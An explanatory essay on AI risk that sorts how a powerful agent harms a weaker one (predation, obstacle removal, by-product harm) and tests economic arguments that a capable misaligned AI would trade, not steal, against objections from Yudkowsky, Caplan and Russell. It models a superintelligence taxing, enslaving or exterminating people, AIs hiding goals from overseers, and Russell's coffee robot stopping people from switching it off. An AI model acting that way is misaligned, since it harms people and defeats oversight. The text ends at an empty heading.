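# Deliberate predation and incidental harm in arguments about AI risk

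## Ways a powerful agent can harm a weaker one

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. The usual fear is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from those its makers or users intended. Researchers disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence would harm people on a large scale, and part of the disagreement is about what it would gain by doing so.

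One argument for optimism about AI risk, the opportunity-cost argument, is that the more an agent can earn by harmless means, the less reason it has to harm others for gain. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up by making it. Able people seldom steal, because they have better ways to make a living, and Gary Becker's economic model of crime rests on this kind of comparison. A very capable AI would have excellent alternatives to crime, so it would give up a great deal by turning to crime.

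The objection is that many of the feared catastrophes involve no choice that resembles a crime. A builder who clears a wood for houses kills many of the animals living there, but he never weighs robbing them against honest work. If an AI harmed people in this way while pursuing an unrelated goal, having good alternatives to crime would not stop it.

Judging between the two takes some vocabulary, because "harm" covers several different relations between a strong agent and a weak one.

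### Attitude and causal role

People who discuss AI risk often conflate how the agent regards the victim with what role the harm plays in the agent's plan.

A hostile agent wants the victim to fare badly and will give something up to bring that about. An indifferent agent gives the victim's welfare no weight. Indifference alone doesn't show whether the agent will cause harm, or how.

Harm to a weaker agent can relate to a powerful agent's plan in three main ways. *Predation* is harm in which the agent gains from the victim or the victim's goods. A pickpocket is a predator in this sense even if he has nothing against his victims. *Obstacle removal* is deliberate harm to a victim who stands in the way or might interfere; the agent would be as well off had the victim never existed. *By-product harm* is a side effect of carrying out the plan that does not help it succeed, whether or not the agent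 foresaw it. When it falls on other people, economists would usually call it an externality, a harm that an activity imposes on others and that the agent does not bear.

An agent's attitude toward its victim does not determine whether it does harm on purpose or as a side effect. A man may loathe his neighbour and still flood the neighbour's cellar by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of surgeons who amputate limbs to save lives, doing the damage on purpose but regretting the disfigurement and bearing the patient no ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligence would be lethal, allows for both kinds of harm. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, he told a New York Times podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to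 wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect".

An agent may also want harm for its own sake, as a sadist does. This harm fits none of the three kinds because it serves no further plan. Neither the opportunity-cost argument nor the objection depends on the AI being sadistic.

### Means, side effects and Quinn's distinction

Moral philosophers have worked on the causal question for centuries, mostly through the doctrine of double effect. They usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who observed in discussing self-defence that one act may have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a grave harm that he foresees but does not intend while doing good, even if he may not use the same harm as a means to that good.

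The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. Even if both kill the same number with the same certainty, defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and may excuse the tactical bomber, because only the terror bomber needs the civilians to be harmed for his plan to work.

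Harm caused as a side effect can still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine of double effect requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and any plausible version also requires the agent to look for less harmful ways to achieve that good. Seth Lazar adds in the encyclopedia's entry on war that unintended killings are nearly as bad as intentional ones when they are wholly negligent or indifferent to the victim. The causal half of the doctrine, the question of whether the agent's plan requires the harm, carries over to AI risk. A person can ask that question purely to predict what an agent will do, without blaming it.

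The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, drew the distinction between the two bombers differently. Under the older doctrine, it depends on whether the agent intends the harm. For Quinn, it depends on whether the agent harms the victim by deliberately involving them in something, expecting that involvement to get him what he wants. He called this direct agency and all other harmful agency indirect. He objected that someone who harms a victim directly presumes "that the victim is available for one's purposes". He thought direct agency could sometimes be justified, but that it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

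Direct agency is opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and eliminative when the agent removes a victim who is an obstacle. Lazar uses this distinction to help explain why killing civilians is usually worse than killing soldiers. An army besieging a city uses the inhabitants' suffering to put pressure on their leaders, which it could not do if the city were empty. Soldiers, by contrast, are mostly killed "to solve a problem that they themselves pose".

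Predation corresponds roughly to Quinn's opportunistic harm, obstacle removal to his eliminative harm, and by-product harm to his indirect agency. The match is inexact because Quinn asked when people may harm one another, while the terms here must also cover theft and the treatment of animals. In the siege case, the besieger may want neither the bodies nor the belongings of the people inside but still gains from them. Predation therefore includes using someone as leverage, a shield or a hostage.

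Someone can be in an agent's way without being hostile to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses a person who innocently blocks someone else's escape from danger. Most people think it wrong to kill the blocker, who threatens nobody. An agent that gave the blocker's welfare no weight would not share that objection.

### Two tests and a farmer

Most cases can be sorted with two questions. The first is whether the agent's plan would lose anything if the victim had never existed, along with the victim's body and belongings. In the case of a pickpocket, this means imagining that both the passenger and the wallet are gone. If the plan would lose something, the agent is getting something from the victim. The second is whether the plan would still succeed if the victim were unharmed. If it would, the harm is not a means to the agent's goal.

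A farmer who keeps sheep and grows barley can harm wild animals in four ways. He hunts deer for meat. He shoots wolves because they kill his lambs. He ploughs a field even though he sees larks nesting in it. He doesn't know that the chemical bath he uses to treat his sheep for parasites drains into a stream and poisons the fish.

| What the farmer does | Would he lose anything if the animals had never existed? | Would his plan succeed if they came through unharmed? | Kind of harm |
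|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts deer for meat | Yes, the venison | No | Predation |
| Shoots wolves | No | No, they would go on killing lambs | Obstacle removal |
| Ploughs up nests | No | Yes | By-product, foreseen |
| Poisons the stream | No | Yes | By-product, unforeseen |

The table does not cover his feelings. He may admire the deer, and he may hate the wolves. If he kept shooting wolves after selling the sheep, that would show he hated them.

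The farmer shoots wolves to keep his lambs alive, so a good fence might serve him as well as a rifle. Obstacle removal often has a harmless substitute like this, provided that keeping the victim out is as easy as killing it. Predation doesn't, because nobody can eat venison without harming a deer. The larks and the fish differ only in that the farmer knows he is harming the larks. If someone tells him about the stream, the harm to the fish becomes a foreseen by-product too, and whether he moves the drain depends on whether he cares about the fish or the anglers downstream, or whether somebody makes him pay. A farmer can also have more than one motive. If he shoots the wolves partly to sell their pelts, he is both removing an obstacle and preying on them.

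In the fourth combination of answers, the plan needs the victim but has no use for the harm. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes someone who asks a wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows. The risk of lightning is about one in a million, and lightning kills him. Without the uncle, the windows would have stayed open, but his death did not help close them. It was a by-product of using him, as most injuries to employees are. Predation therefore requires both that the plan needs the victim to exist and that it would fail if the victim came through unharmed.

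In a companion case, the same person stands to inherit from the uncle and sends him out hoping that lightning will kill him. The errand, the odds and the death are the same in both cases, so someone who watched only the errand could not tell them apart. The companion case is predation because the plan succeeds only if the uncle dies.

### Where the tests strain

Asking whether the plan would still have worked if the victims had come through unharmed has a known weakness. McMahan sets out an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to look dead until the government surrenders. His plan would have worked just as well if they had all been hiding in deep shelters, so under a literal reading of the test, terror bombing would count as causing death only as a by-product. The same argument applies to nearly any deliberate killing, since a plan seldom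 requires death as such. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it.

Quinn's answer to the bomber case is that the bomber certainly intends his explosions to strike the civilians. Quinn's approach is to check whether the plan would succeed if the agent had not done to the victim what he set out to do. But this wording also covers the innocent errand with the uncle, which is why McMahan raised that case against Quinn. Neither wording sorts every case correctly. The literal one is good enough for most purposes, and where its result is as odd as it is for the bomber, it makes sense to consider what the agent set out to do to the victim instead.

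Cleared land is a harder case, and it matters more here because the objection relies on it. Suppose the farmer ploughs a meadow for barley and the hares that lived there starve. The soil would have been just as good without the hares, which suggests that the harm is a by-product. But he has taken the meadow they depended on. If it counts as theirs, then imagining them away with their belongings removes the meadow too, and the harm becomes predation. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory and leaves the question open.

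The other test also gives two answers. The farmer has no trouble with hares that move to the next valley, but he cannot grow barley if they keep this meadow. If there is no next valley, taking and displacement coincide, because no version of the plan gives him the land and leaves the hares well off. The stream is different, since he could pay to reroute the drain and keep every lamb, whereas each hectare he leaves to the hares is a hectare he cannot plant with barley. The builder in the wood is mostly in the same position as the farmer with the meadow. An AI that covered the world's cropland with machinery would be too, except that people plainly do own their fields.

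### What the sentence about atoms describes

Yudkowsky once wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". This describes predation by an indifferent agent, though readers can easily mistake it for by-product harm because it begins by denying hatred. Under the tests, the AI would have less material if people and their bodies were absent, and it could not get that material if it left them unharmed. The farmer's deer are therefore a closer match than his larks.

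Yudkowsky's wording elsewhere supports this reading. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to a challenge from Yudkowsky, quotes a version about a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky wrote that, for such a machine, leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. By contrast, a farmer loses nothing when a lark survives the plough. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares tries to explain why a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. He points to the energy stored in living things and compares the AI to animals that eat plants and other animals for fuel.

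This kind of predation does not require strange or ugly goals either. Carlsmith applies the atoms sentence to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being. An agent that followed this view without limit would also have a use for human bodies, as raw material for whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure.

In the challenge that Caplan quotes, the point about atoms falls under instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The thesis applies unevenly to the three kinds of harm. A need for resources gives an agent a reason to prey on whoever has them or to take the land they live on. A need to preserve itself gives it a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. By-product harm requires neither motive, though an agent that gathers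 more resources will probably do more, and so cause more of this harm.

Confusing an agent's attitude with its causal role therefore leads to two mistakes. Some people answer a by-product threat with the opportunity-cost argument, which says that a capable AI could grow rich by trade and would not need to rob anyone. That may well be true, but it is irrelevant to harms like the poisoned stream, because the farmer never poisoned it to get the fish. Others assume that an agent without hostility cannot be a predator, so they read the atoms sentence as a warning about accidents, to which the opportunity-cost argument would be irrelevant. But the argument is at least relevant to that threat, because an AI that wants atoms might find some that are easier to get elsewhere. In the same way, the farmer would leave the deer alone if beef became cheap enough, but his sheep bath would still drain into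 the stream.

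## The view that capable agents have better options than harming others

Supporters of the opportunity-cost argument expect a capable AI to have better options than harming people, even if it gives their welfare no weight. Similarly, a farmer may stop hunting deer when beef becomes cheap without growing fonder of deer. The argument comes from the economics of crime.

### Becker's offender

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. He did not rely on older theories that traced crime to skull shape, upbringing or disenchantment with society. In his account, criminals want much the same things as everyone else, but they stand to gain more from crime or to lose less by it.

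The simplest version supposes that the agent cares only about the average result and neither likes nor dislikes risk. Let g be the gain from the crime, p the chance that the police catch him, F the penalty if they do, and w what he could earn lawfully in the same time. Crime pays when

g − pF > w.

Suppose a crime brings a gain g of 50, and the chance p of being punished is 0.2, with a penalty F of 100. The expected penalty is 20, so the crime nets 30 on average. An agent who could earn 20 from honest work instead is better off committing the crime, while one who could earn 40 is better off working. The two agents have the same opportunities for crime and the same lack of scruples, and differ only in what they can earn honestly.

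Becker noted that a rise in lawful income should reduce the number of offences. He also pointed out that a prison sentence costs a high earner more than a low earner, because part of the cost is lost pay. An able person therefore gives up more by turning to crime and loses more if imprisoned.

The inequality leaves out the victim's loss. Becker counts that loss when he works out how much a society should spend on police and courts, but the offender ignores it. Because the model already assumes an agent that is indifferent to its victims, it is easy to apply to a misaligned AI.

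Deterrence also depends on an agent's attitude to risk. If the police double the chance of catching someone and the courts halve the penalty, pF stays the same and a risk-neutral agent behaves as before. Becker showed that someone who enjoys risk responds more to the chance of conviction, while someone who dislikes it responds more to the size of the penalty. An AI that tried to seize power would risk a very large loss for a very large gain, so an AI that disliked risk would want much better odds than a risk-neutral one before trying.

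### When ability makes crime more profitable

Greater ability can raise an agent's lawful earnings, but it can also raise its gains from crime and lower its chance of being caught. The third agent below is better than the other two at every task, including theft.

| Agent | Gain (g) | Chance of capture (p) | Penalty (F) | Crime nets (g − pF) | Lawful earnings (w) | Does crime pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
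| Low earner | 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Better earner | 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Far more capable agent | 500 | 0.02 | 100 | 498 | 400 | Yes |

The third agent earns ten times as much lawfully as the second, but its return from crime is nearly seventeen times as high. To deter it, a court would have to raise the penalty from 100 to more than 5,000. So the argument requires that capable agents' lawful returns grow faster than their criminal ones, or at least start ahead and stay ahead, not just that these agents can earn a good living honestly. The model doesn't determine whether that happens, though crime data can help show whether it does among people.

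The inequality also assumes that crime replaces honest work. This is true of a burglar who would otherwise be working a night shift, but an embezzler keeps drawing his salary while he steals. His job still deters him, because he would lose it if his employer found out, but the lost salary is now part of the penalty. He gains by stealing when g > p(F + w).

With that change, the agent who earns 40 in the first set of figures would steal, since the gain of 50 exceeds an expected loss of 28, and only someone earning more than 150 would stay honest. The far more capable agent would have to earn more than 24,900 to stay honest. An AI may be closer to the embezzler than to the burglar, because many copies of a program can run at once and a theft by one need not interrupt the others. The theft would still have an opportunity cost, though perhaps a small one, because it would use computing power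 that could have gone to something else.

### Barnett's case for lawful accumulation

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, applies this reasoning to AI in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it. He imagines a paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability. If it turned to theft or fraud, people might shut it down, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could pursue the same alien goal lawfully by taking a job and spending its wages on paperclips.

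Barnett therefore proposes giving such AIs legal freedoms if they ask for them. In the inequality, an AI that isn't allowed to own anything has a w of zero, so any crime with a positive return is a better option. Legal rights would raise w and, he argues, give a misaligned AI less reason to hide its goals from people who might modify it or switch it off. He thinks that under well-designed laws most unaligned agents would have "no compelling instrumental reason to harm humans". He makes an exception for AIs that value theft for its own sake, which he expects to be rare.

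A commenter on the post objected that lawful and unlawful gains can add up. An AI that can own property will get more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can own property and also secretly start a pandemic may get more still. Such an AI would be like an embezzler, who collects a salary while stealing from the employer. Barnett replied that people could write laws that a very wide range of agents would do best by obeying. That is plausible for an AI of human ability, which the authorities could catch and punish, but less clear for an AI that they couldn't.

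Barnett makes a different argument about very powerful agents, which is that they may find it easier to trade with the weak than to exterminate them. He uses the example of mosquitoes to dispute the common assumption that the strong wipe out the weak when it suits them. Eradicating mosquitoes would be extremely difficult and would damage the environment, while supplying them with stored blood from cattle or pigs would be fairly easy. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting in return, even people who cared nothing for them would do well to accept. He thinks the obstacle is that mosquitoes can't make agreements, and that the difference in power has little to do with it.

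Killing mosquitoes to prevent bites is obstacle removal, so this version of the argument applies beyond theft, to any agent that has someone in its way and wants the cheapest remedy. Barnett accepts that better technology might make extermination cheaper, but he asks why it would not make trade cheaper at a similar rate. That is a fair question for anyone who is sure that trade will be the more expensive option. However, the assumption that both costs fall together also needs support, as did the similar assumption about lawful and criminal earnings.

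### War and the size of the settlement

Barnett also argues that fighting is usually wasteful. An attempt to take over the world might fail or be discovered early, and a war destroys things that both sides want. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational parties to bargaining failures because a difference in values alone does not explain them.

A bargain should be available because war destroys some of the resources being contested. Suppose that people and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, that a war would destroy 20, and that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning the rest. The AI can expect 72 from war, and people 8. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 72 and 92 leaves both sides better off than fighting. This holds whatever the AI wants the resources for, provided that the two sides can find the bargain and trust each other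 to keep it.

By the same calculation, people may get very little from a bargain. If the AI were 99 per cent sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the world's resources, people could expect about 1 per cent from fighting and no more than about 2 per cent from a settlement. The calculation doesn't show whether 2 per cent would be enough to keep everyone alive. People have almost nothing to bargain with if the AI would lose very little in a war, and that loss is likely to shrink as the AI becomes more capable.

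Barnett calls the violent disempowerment of humanity unlikely but possible, and he says that his case for building AI quickly "depends in large part on the risk being low". The only available figure for extinction comes from a critic who corresponded with him. According to this critic, Barnett put the chance that misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction at around 5 per cent, assuming that AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. That estimate is low by the standards of people who expect catastrophe, but it still allows for many cases in which the argument fails.

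### What a thief does to the economy

A thief may also lose future business. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make repeated small trades that benefit both. The prospect of further trades changes each side's best strategy, because whichever side attacks gives up those trades.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, makes a related argument that does not depend on people being useful. He is concerned with what he calls "violent robot revolution" in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (*48*, 2026). In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win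 a war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason they hold back is that a seizure on that scale would destroy confidence in property everywhere. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would have reason to leave human property alone. An AI that joined in robbing people would risk being robbed next, and it would find less to buy once others stopped working and investing. He reads Salib and Goldstein as assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour, but his own argument would still apply to people who had no work left to sell and lived entirely off their investments.

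The argument requires many AIs that cannot fully trust one another. Assadi accepts that it would fail if one AI quickly outstripped everyone else, since there would be no other owners to alarm. He puts a 5 to 10 per cent chance on the kind of runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI. The argument would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they did not need property rules, or if they settled on a rule that protected only each other.

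The last possibility seems the most awkward for the Alaskan comparison. If a rule let the other states plunder Alaska, people in Ohio would know that it could be used against them next. But AIs would have less to fear from a rule that allowed only humans to be plundered, because no AI is going to become human. Assadi answers that AIs will probably enter the economy gradually and work in organisations alongside people, so other dividing lines will matter more. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make the line between humans and AIs more prominent. But he also says that the colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible historical case of a total seizure that served the interests of those who carried it out. There, a far more advanced society met a small and isolated one with no authorities to negotiate with. He expects the risk from AI to be greatest if a powerful and sharply separate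 society of AIs appears suddenly.

### Sanctions and rival superintelligences

Most of these arguments assume that people start with some protection from courts, trading partners or other AIs. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first version 2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, removes these protections one at a time. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

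In the first model, people can still punish the superintelligence, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. Whether they will depends on what punishment costs them. If a theft does 50 worth of harm, they will punish it at a cost of 30 but not at a cost of 80. The superintelligence knows this, so it buys its zinc in the first case and steals it in the second. In the simple version of Becker's model, the agent takes the chance and size of the penalty as given, whereas here a penalty deters only if people would want to carry it out.

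Thompson adds that any agent with a final goal has reason to economise, since it can put whatever it saves toward that goal. He suggests that economising may be instrumentally convergent, like acquiring resources. If so, even an AI with very strange aims would respond to prices and penalties.

In the second model, the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People can move part of their zinc production from one territory to another, and if the local ruler takes everything, they leave for good. The ruler may therefore prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay. This works only if the rival would take less, as Thompson assumes, because people would gain nothing by fleeing to a ruler that took just as much.

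### When taxing people beats robbing them

In Thompson's third model, there are no rivals, and people cannot punish the superintelligence or escape from it. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off it. Instead of skimming, the superintelligence can tax people and leave them enough zinc that they have a reason to produce more.

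Suppose the superintelligence takes everything in the first period and gets S. It then gets only s in each later period, because people have little reason to produce. If it taxes instead, it gets T in every period, where T is less than S but more than s. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit received next period. A patient agent has a d close to 1.

Taxing for ever is worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in every later period, or S + ds/(1 − d). So taxing is at least as good when

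T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra amount that theft brings in today. Taxing becomes more attractive the more patient the agent is and the more theft damages later production. The condition for skimming in the second model is the same, except that output falls because people leave.

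With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, the condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so theft is worth more than taxing unless d is at least about 0.67. If d is 0.8, taxing is worth 200 and theft 140. If d is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and theft 110, so the superintelligence takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers hope to make AIs less dangerous by giving them short-term goals. Thompson concludes that such an AI might be less inclined to seek power, but if it were powerful anyway, it would have less reason to spare the people it could tax.

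An agent can expect to live a long time and still be impatient in the relevant sense. Suppose the superintelligence could double its resources each period by investing them. A unit now would be worth two units next period, so the superintelligence's d would be 0.5 however long it expected to live, and with the figures above it would take everything. In this case, having excellent uses for resources makes theft more attractive, the opposite of what the opportunity-cost argument suggests.

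The condition also depends heavily on s. Thompson keeps s low because people who have lost everything stop producing. But if machines could work the mines nearly as well as the miners, s might be 35, and d would have to be at least 0.92. At an s of 45, theft would bring in more than taxation both immediately and later, so even a very patient agent would do better by stealing from the miners.

Thompson defends this view with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. A superintelligence might be the best miner in the world and still gain more by leaving the mining to people while it did more valuable work, such as designing tiny machines or engineering interstellar travel. This gives people something to offer, but it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth more than the land, food and energy they use. If the resources that keep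 a miner alive could run a robot that produces more zinc, a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would choose the robot.

Patience can even lead an agent to exterminate the weaker party. A patient ruler in Thompson's model keeps people because they are a source of income, but in Barnett's mosquito example the weaker party is an expense. Suppose that extermination costs 50 once and keeping the peace costs 5 in every period. With a discount factor d of 0.8, peace costs 25 in total, so the agent would choose it. At 0.95, peace costs 100, so a patient agent would choose extermination.

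Where the condition does hold, the outcome is far milder than extinction, but it is still predation and not a partnership. Thompson himself says that "taxing is a kind of theft", and in his model the superintelligence never pays for anything, because taxing always brings in more than buying. It might commit to a fixed tax rate, since people who trusted the limit would produce more. Thompson also considers slavery, where the same logic applies. A patient owner would feed people, treat their illnesses and educate them if that raised what it could extract from them over time.

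### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last model, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. He adapts the model from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People first choose whether to produce a large surplus, which the superintelligence will steal, or only enough to live on.

If people produce only enough to live on, a superintelligence would gain little by robbing them. It would do better to ignore them and use its energy and computing power elsewhere. This is the simplest form of the opportunity-cost argument, and it makes people's safety depend on their being poor.

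Both sides can do better than this because the superintelligence would still like more zinc. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can pay in advance and wait for delivery. Let E be the value of the zinc it buys, I the value of ignoring people, and b the discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance when bE is at least I. If E is 50 and I is 30, b must be at least 0.6. A less patient superintelligence ignores people and leaves them at subsistence.

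In the model, the superintelligence can only steal, trade or ignore. It cannot force people to mine, although an agent strong enough to take whatever it liked could presumably do that too. Thompson deals with forced labour only where the superintelligence has a long-term stake in what people produce.

Thompson concludes from the four models that the worst outcome, in which the superintelligence takes everything, requires three conditions at once. People must be unable to impose credible sanctions, they must have no way to leave, and the superintelligence must be short-sighted.

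That conclusion depends on what the superintelligence wants. A mine produces zinc only while someone works it, so a thief who ruins the miners loses zinc later. A superintelligence that wanted the land under the miners' houses, or the atoms in their bodies, would lose much less by getting rid of them. Thompson's analysis is about an AI that wants what people produce, apart from brief remarks on pollution and on paying an AI to stop harmful activities.

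If the argument is sound, it gives a reason to expect less predation from two sorts of capable agent, whether or not they care about people. The first can gain more by lawful means than by theft, even allowing for how good a thief it would be. The second gains more from people who keep producing than it could get by taking what they have and replacing them.

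## The view that this argument overlooks harm done as a by-product

The objection to the opportunity-cost argument is that honest work can also do a great deal of damage. A farmer who breeds sheep instead of stealing them will drain more pesticide from his sheep dip into the stream, and he will poison more fish as his flock grows.

The best-known warnings about superintelligence include this objection, but they mix it with claims about predation and obstacle removal.

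### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom claim

The sentence about atoms comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system using molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He writes that this would be fatal for people unless the AI considered its effect on them when choosing the new arrangement. That is a claim about by-products, because people would die from a change that did not need their deaths. In the next sentence he says that the AI could use their atoms, which is a claim about predation.

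The two claims need different evidence. The predation claim holds only if human bodies or belongings are worth the trouble of taking, while the by-product claim requires only that the AI change something people depend on, such as the climate or the air. An AI that got all its material from asteroids would have no use for human atoms, but people could still freeze if it built something large enough to block the sunlight.

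Yudkowsky (2016) later described a much larger loss. If nothing changes, he expects self-replicating probes to spread from Earth at nearly the speed of light and turn every galaxy they can reach into something people would consider almost worthless. Most of that matter belongs to nobody, so the loss would mainly be what people and their descendants might have done with it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally that people should assume a superintelligence "would be able to achieve whatever goals it has", and that its whole motivation system therefore needs to be friendly to humans. His claim covers every kind of harm, since he does not specify how an unfriendly system would cause it.

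### Caplan's reply

The 2016 text began as an answer to Caplan, who had listed unfriendly AI among several disasters he thought unlikely and asked pessimists why they feared one more than the rest. Yudkowsky set out four statements and asked Caplan which he denied.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's reply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice | Agrees that they are not automatically nice, and finds the rest too full of jargon to judge |
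| An AI can harm people without hating them, because it has a use for their matter and for other resources | Agrees |
| AIs may become more capable very quickly, or far more capable than people | Disagrees, "at least in spirit" |
| Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem | Disagrees |

The second statement is an objection to the optimists based on their own concept of opportunity cost. Becker's criminal gives up lawful income by stealing, and Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer gives up paperclips by leaving people alive. A machine that becomes ten times better at turning matter into paperclips gives up ten times as many by leaving the same matter alone, so greater ability raises the opportunity cost of restraint as well as of crime. How significant that loss would be to the machine is a separate question.

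Caplan accepted the second statement in one word, without arguing, as an economist might, that a capable machine would do better by trading. He disputed the speed of the change, and thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond human level. He also wanted a probability with a date attached, because almost anything is possible. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but said nobody could forecast the timing well. He inferred from his own plans that he was working to a horizon of 8 to 40 years. Both men wrote years before AI systems could hold a fluent conversation, so their views on the pace are not much of a guide now.

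Speed also matters for harm done as a by-product. People who can watch a harm build up over decades have time to pass laws against it, but they lose that chance if the harm arrives within months.

Caplan called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. He considered this no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist.

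Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build one by accident. Another commenter pointed out that Caplan's agreement with the second statement seemed to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident. The objection is a good one, because a machine with an ordinary goal and a reason to take what people need can be dangerous without a government making it malicious. The builder who clears a wood may be perfectly nice, so Caplan's emphasis on niceness also overlooks harm done as a by-product.

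The two later made a bet. Caplan (2017), who calls Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful", paid him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. At a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so someone who could invest at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side and expect to break even while thinking disaster impossible. The terms are therefore little evidence of how likely either man thought disaster was. The bet also treats an AI that consumes people the same as one that ruins the planet as a side effect.

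### Whether an AI needs a drive to dominate

The Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador offer a related reason for optimism in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

LeCun and Zador describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate one another and so to reproduce. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, but the females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. LeCun and Zador conclude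 that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting an AI to enjoy power. But its main premise, that intelligence can serve whatever goal people set, is close to the first statement on Yudkowsky's list. The remaining dispute is about how a system with no such instincts would pursue its goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed this in a public exchange with LeCun and Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the excerpt that Parlons Futur reproduces, he describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". But it cannot fetch coffee while it is off, so if it is capable, it has a reason to stop anyone who might turn it off. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical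 observation".

The same reasoning applies to resources. The coffee robot would do its job more reliably with a spare battery, a second robot and a private store of beans, so it would have reason to acquire them even if it didn't value possessions for their own sake. Similarly, people poison ants that get into the kitchen without having any instinct to dominate them.

Russell's example shows that such a motive can arise, but not how often it would. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) often agreed with Russell but thought both sides had missed the question they needed to settle, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best course for an AI, given its environment and the range of goals it might have. A robot that fetches one cup from the next room has little use for power, while one that must supply coffee to a city for a century has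 a lot.

The coffee robot acts against people because they might interfere, so this is a case of obstacle removal. The robot might also scald a cat by accident while carrying the coffee, which would require neither a drive to dominate nor a plan to gain resources. LeCun and Zador would probably accept that AI can cause harm in this way, since they include economic disruption and failures in life-critical applications among its real risks.

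### Harm that comes with honest work

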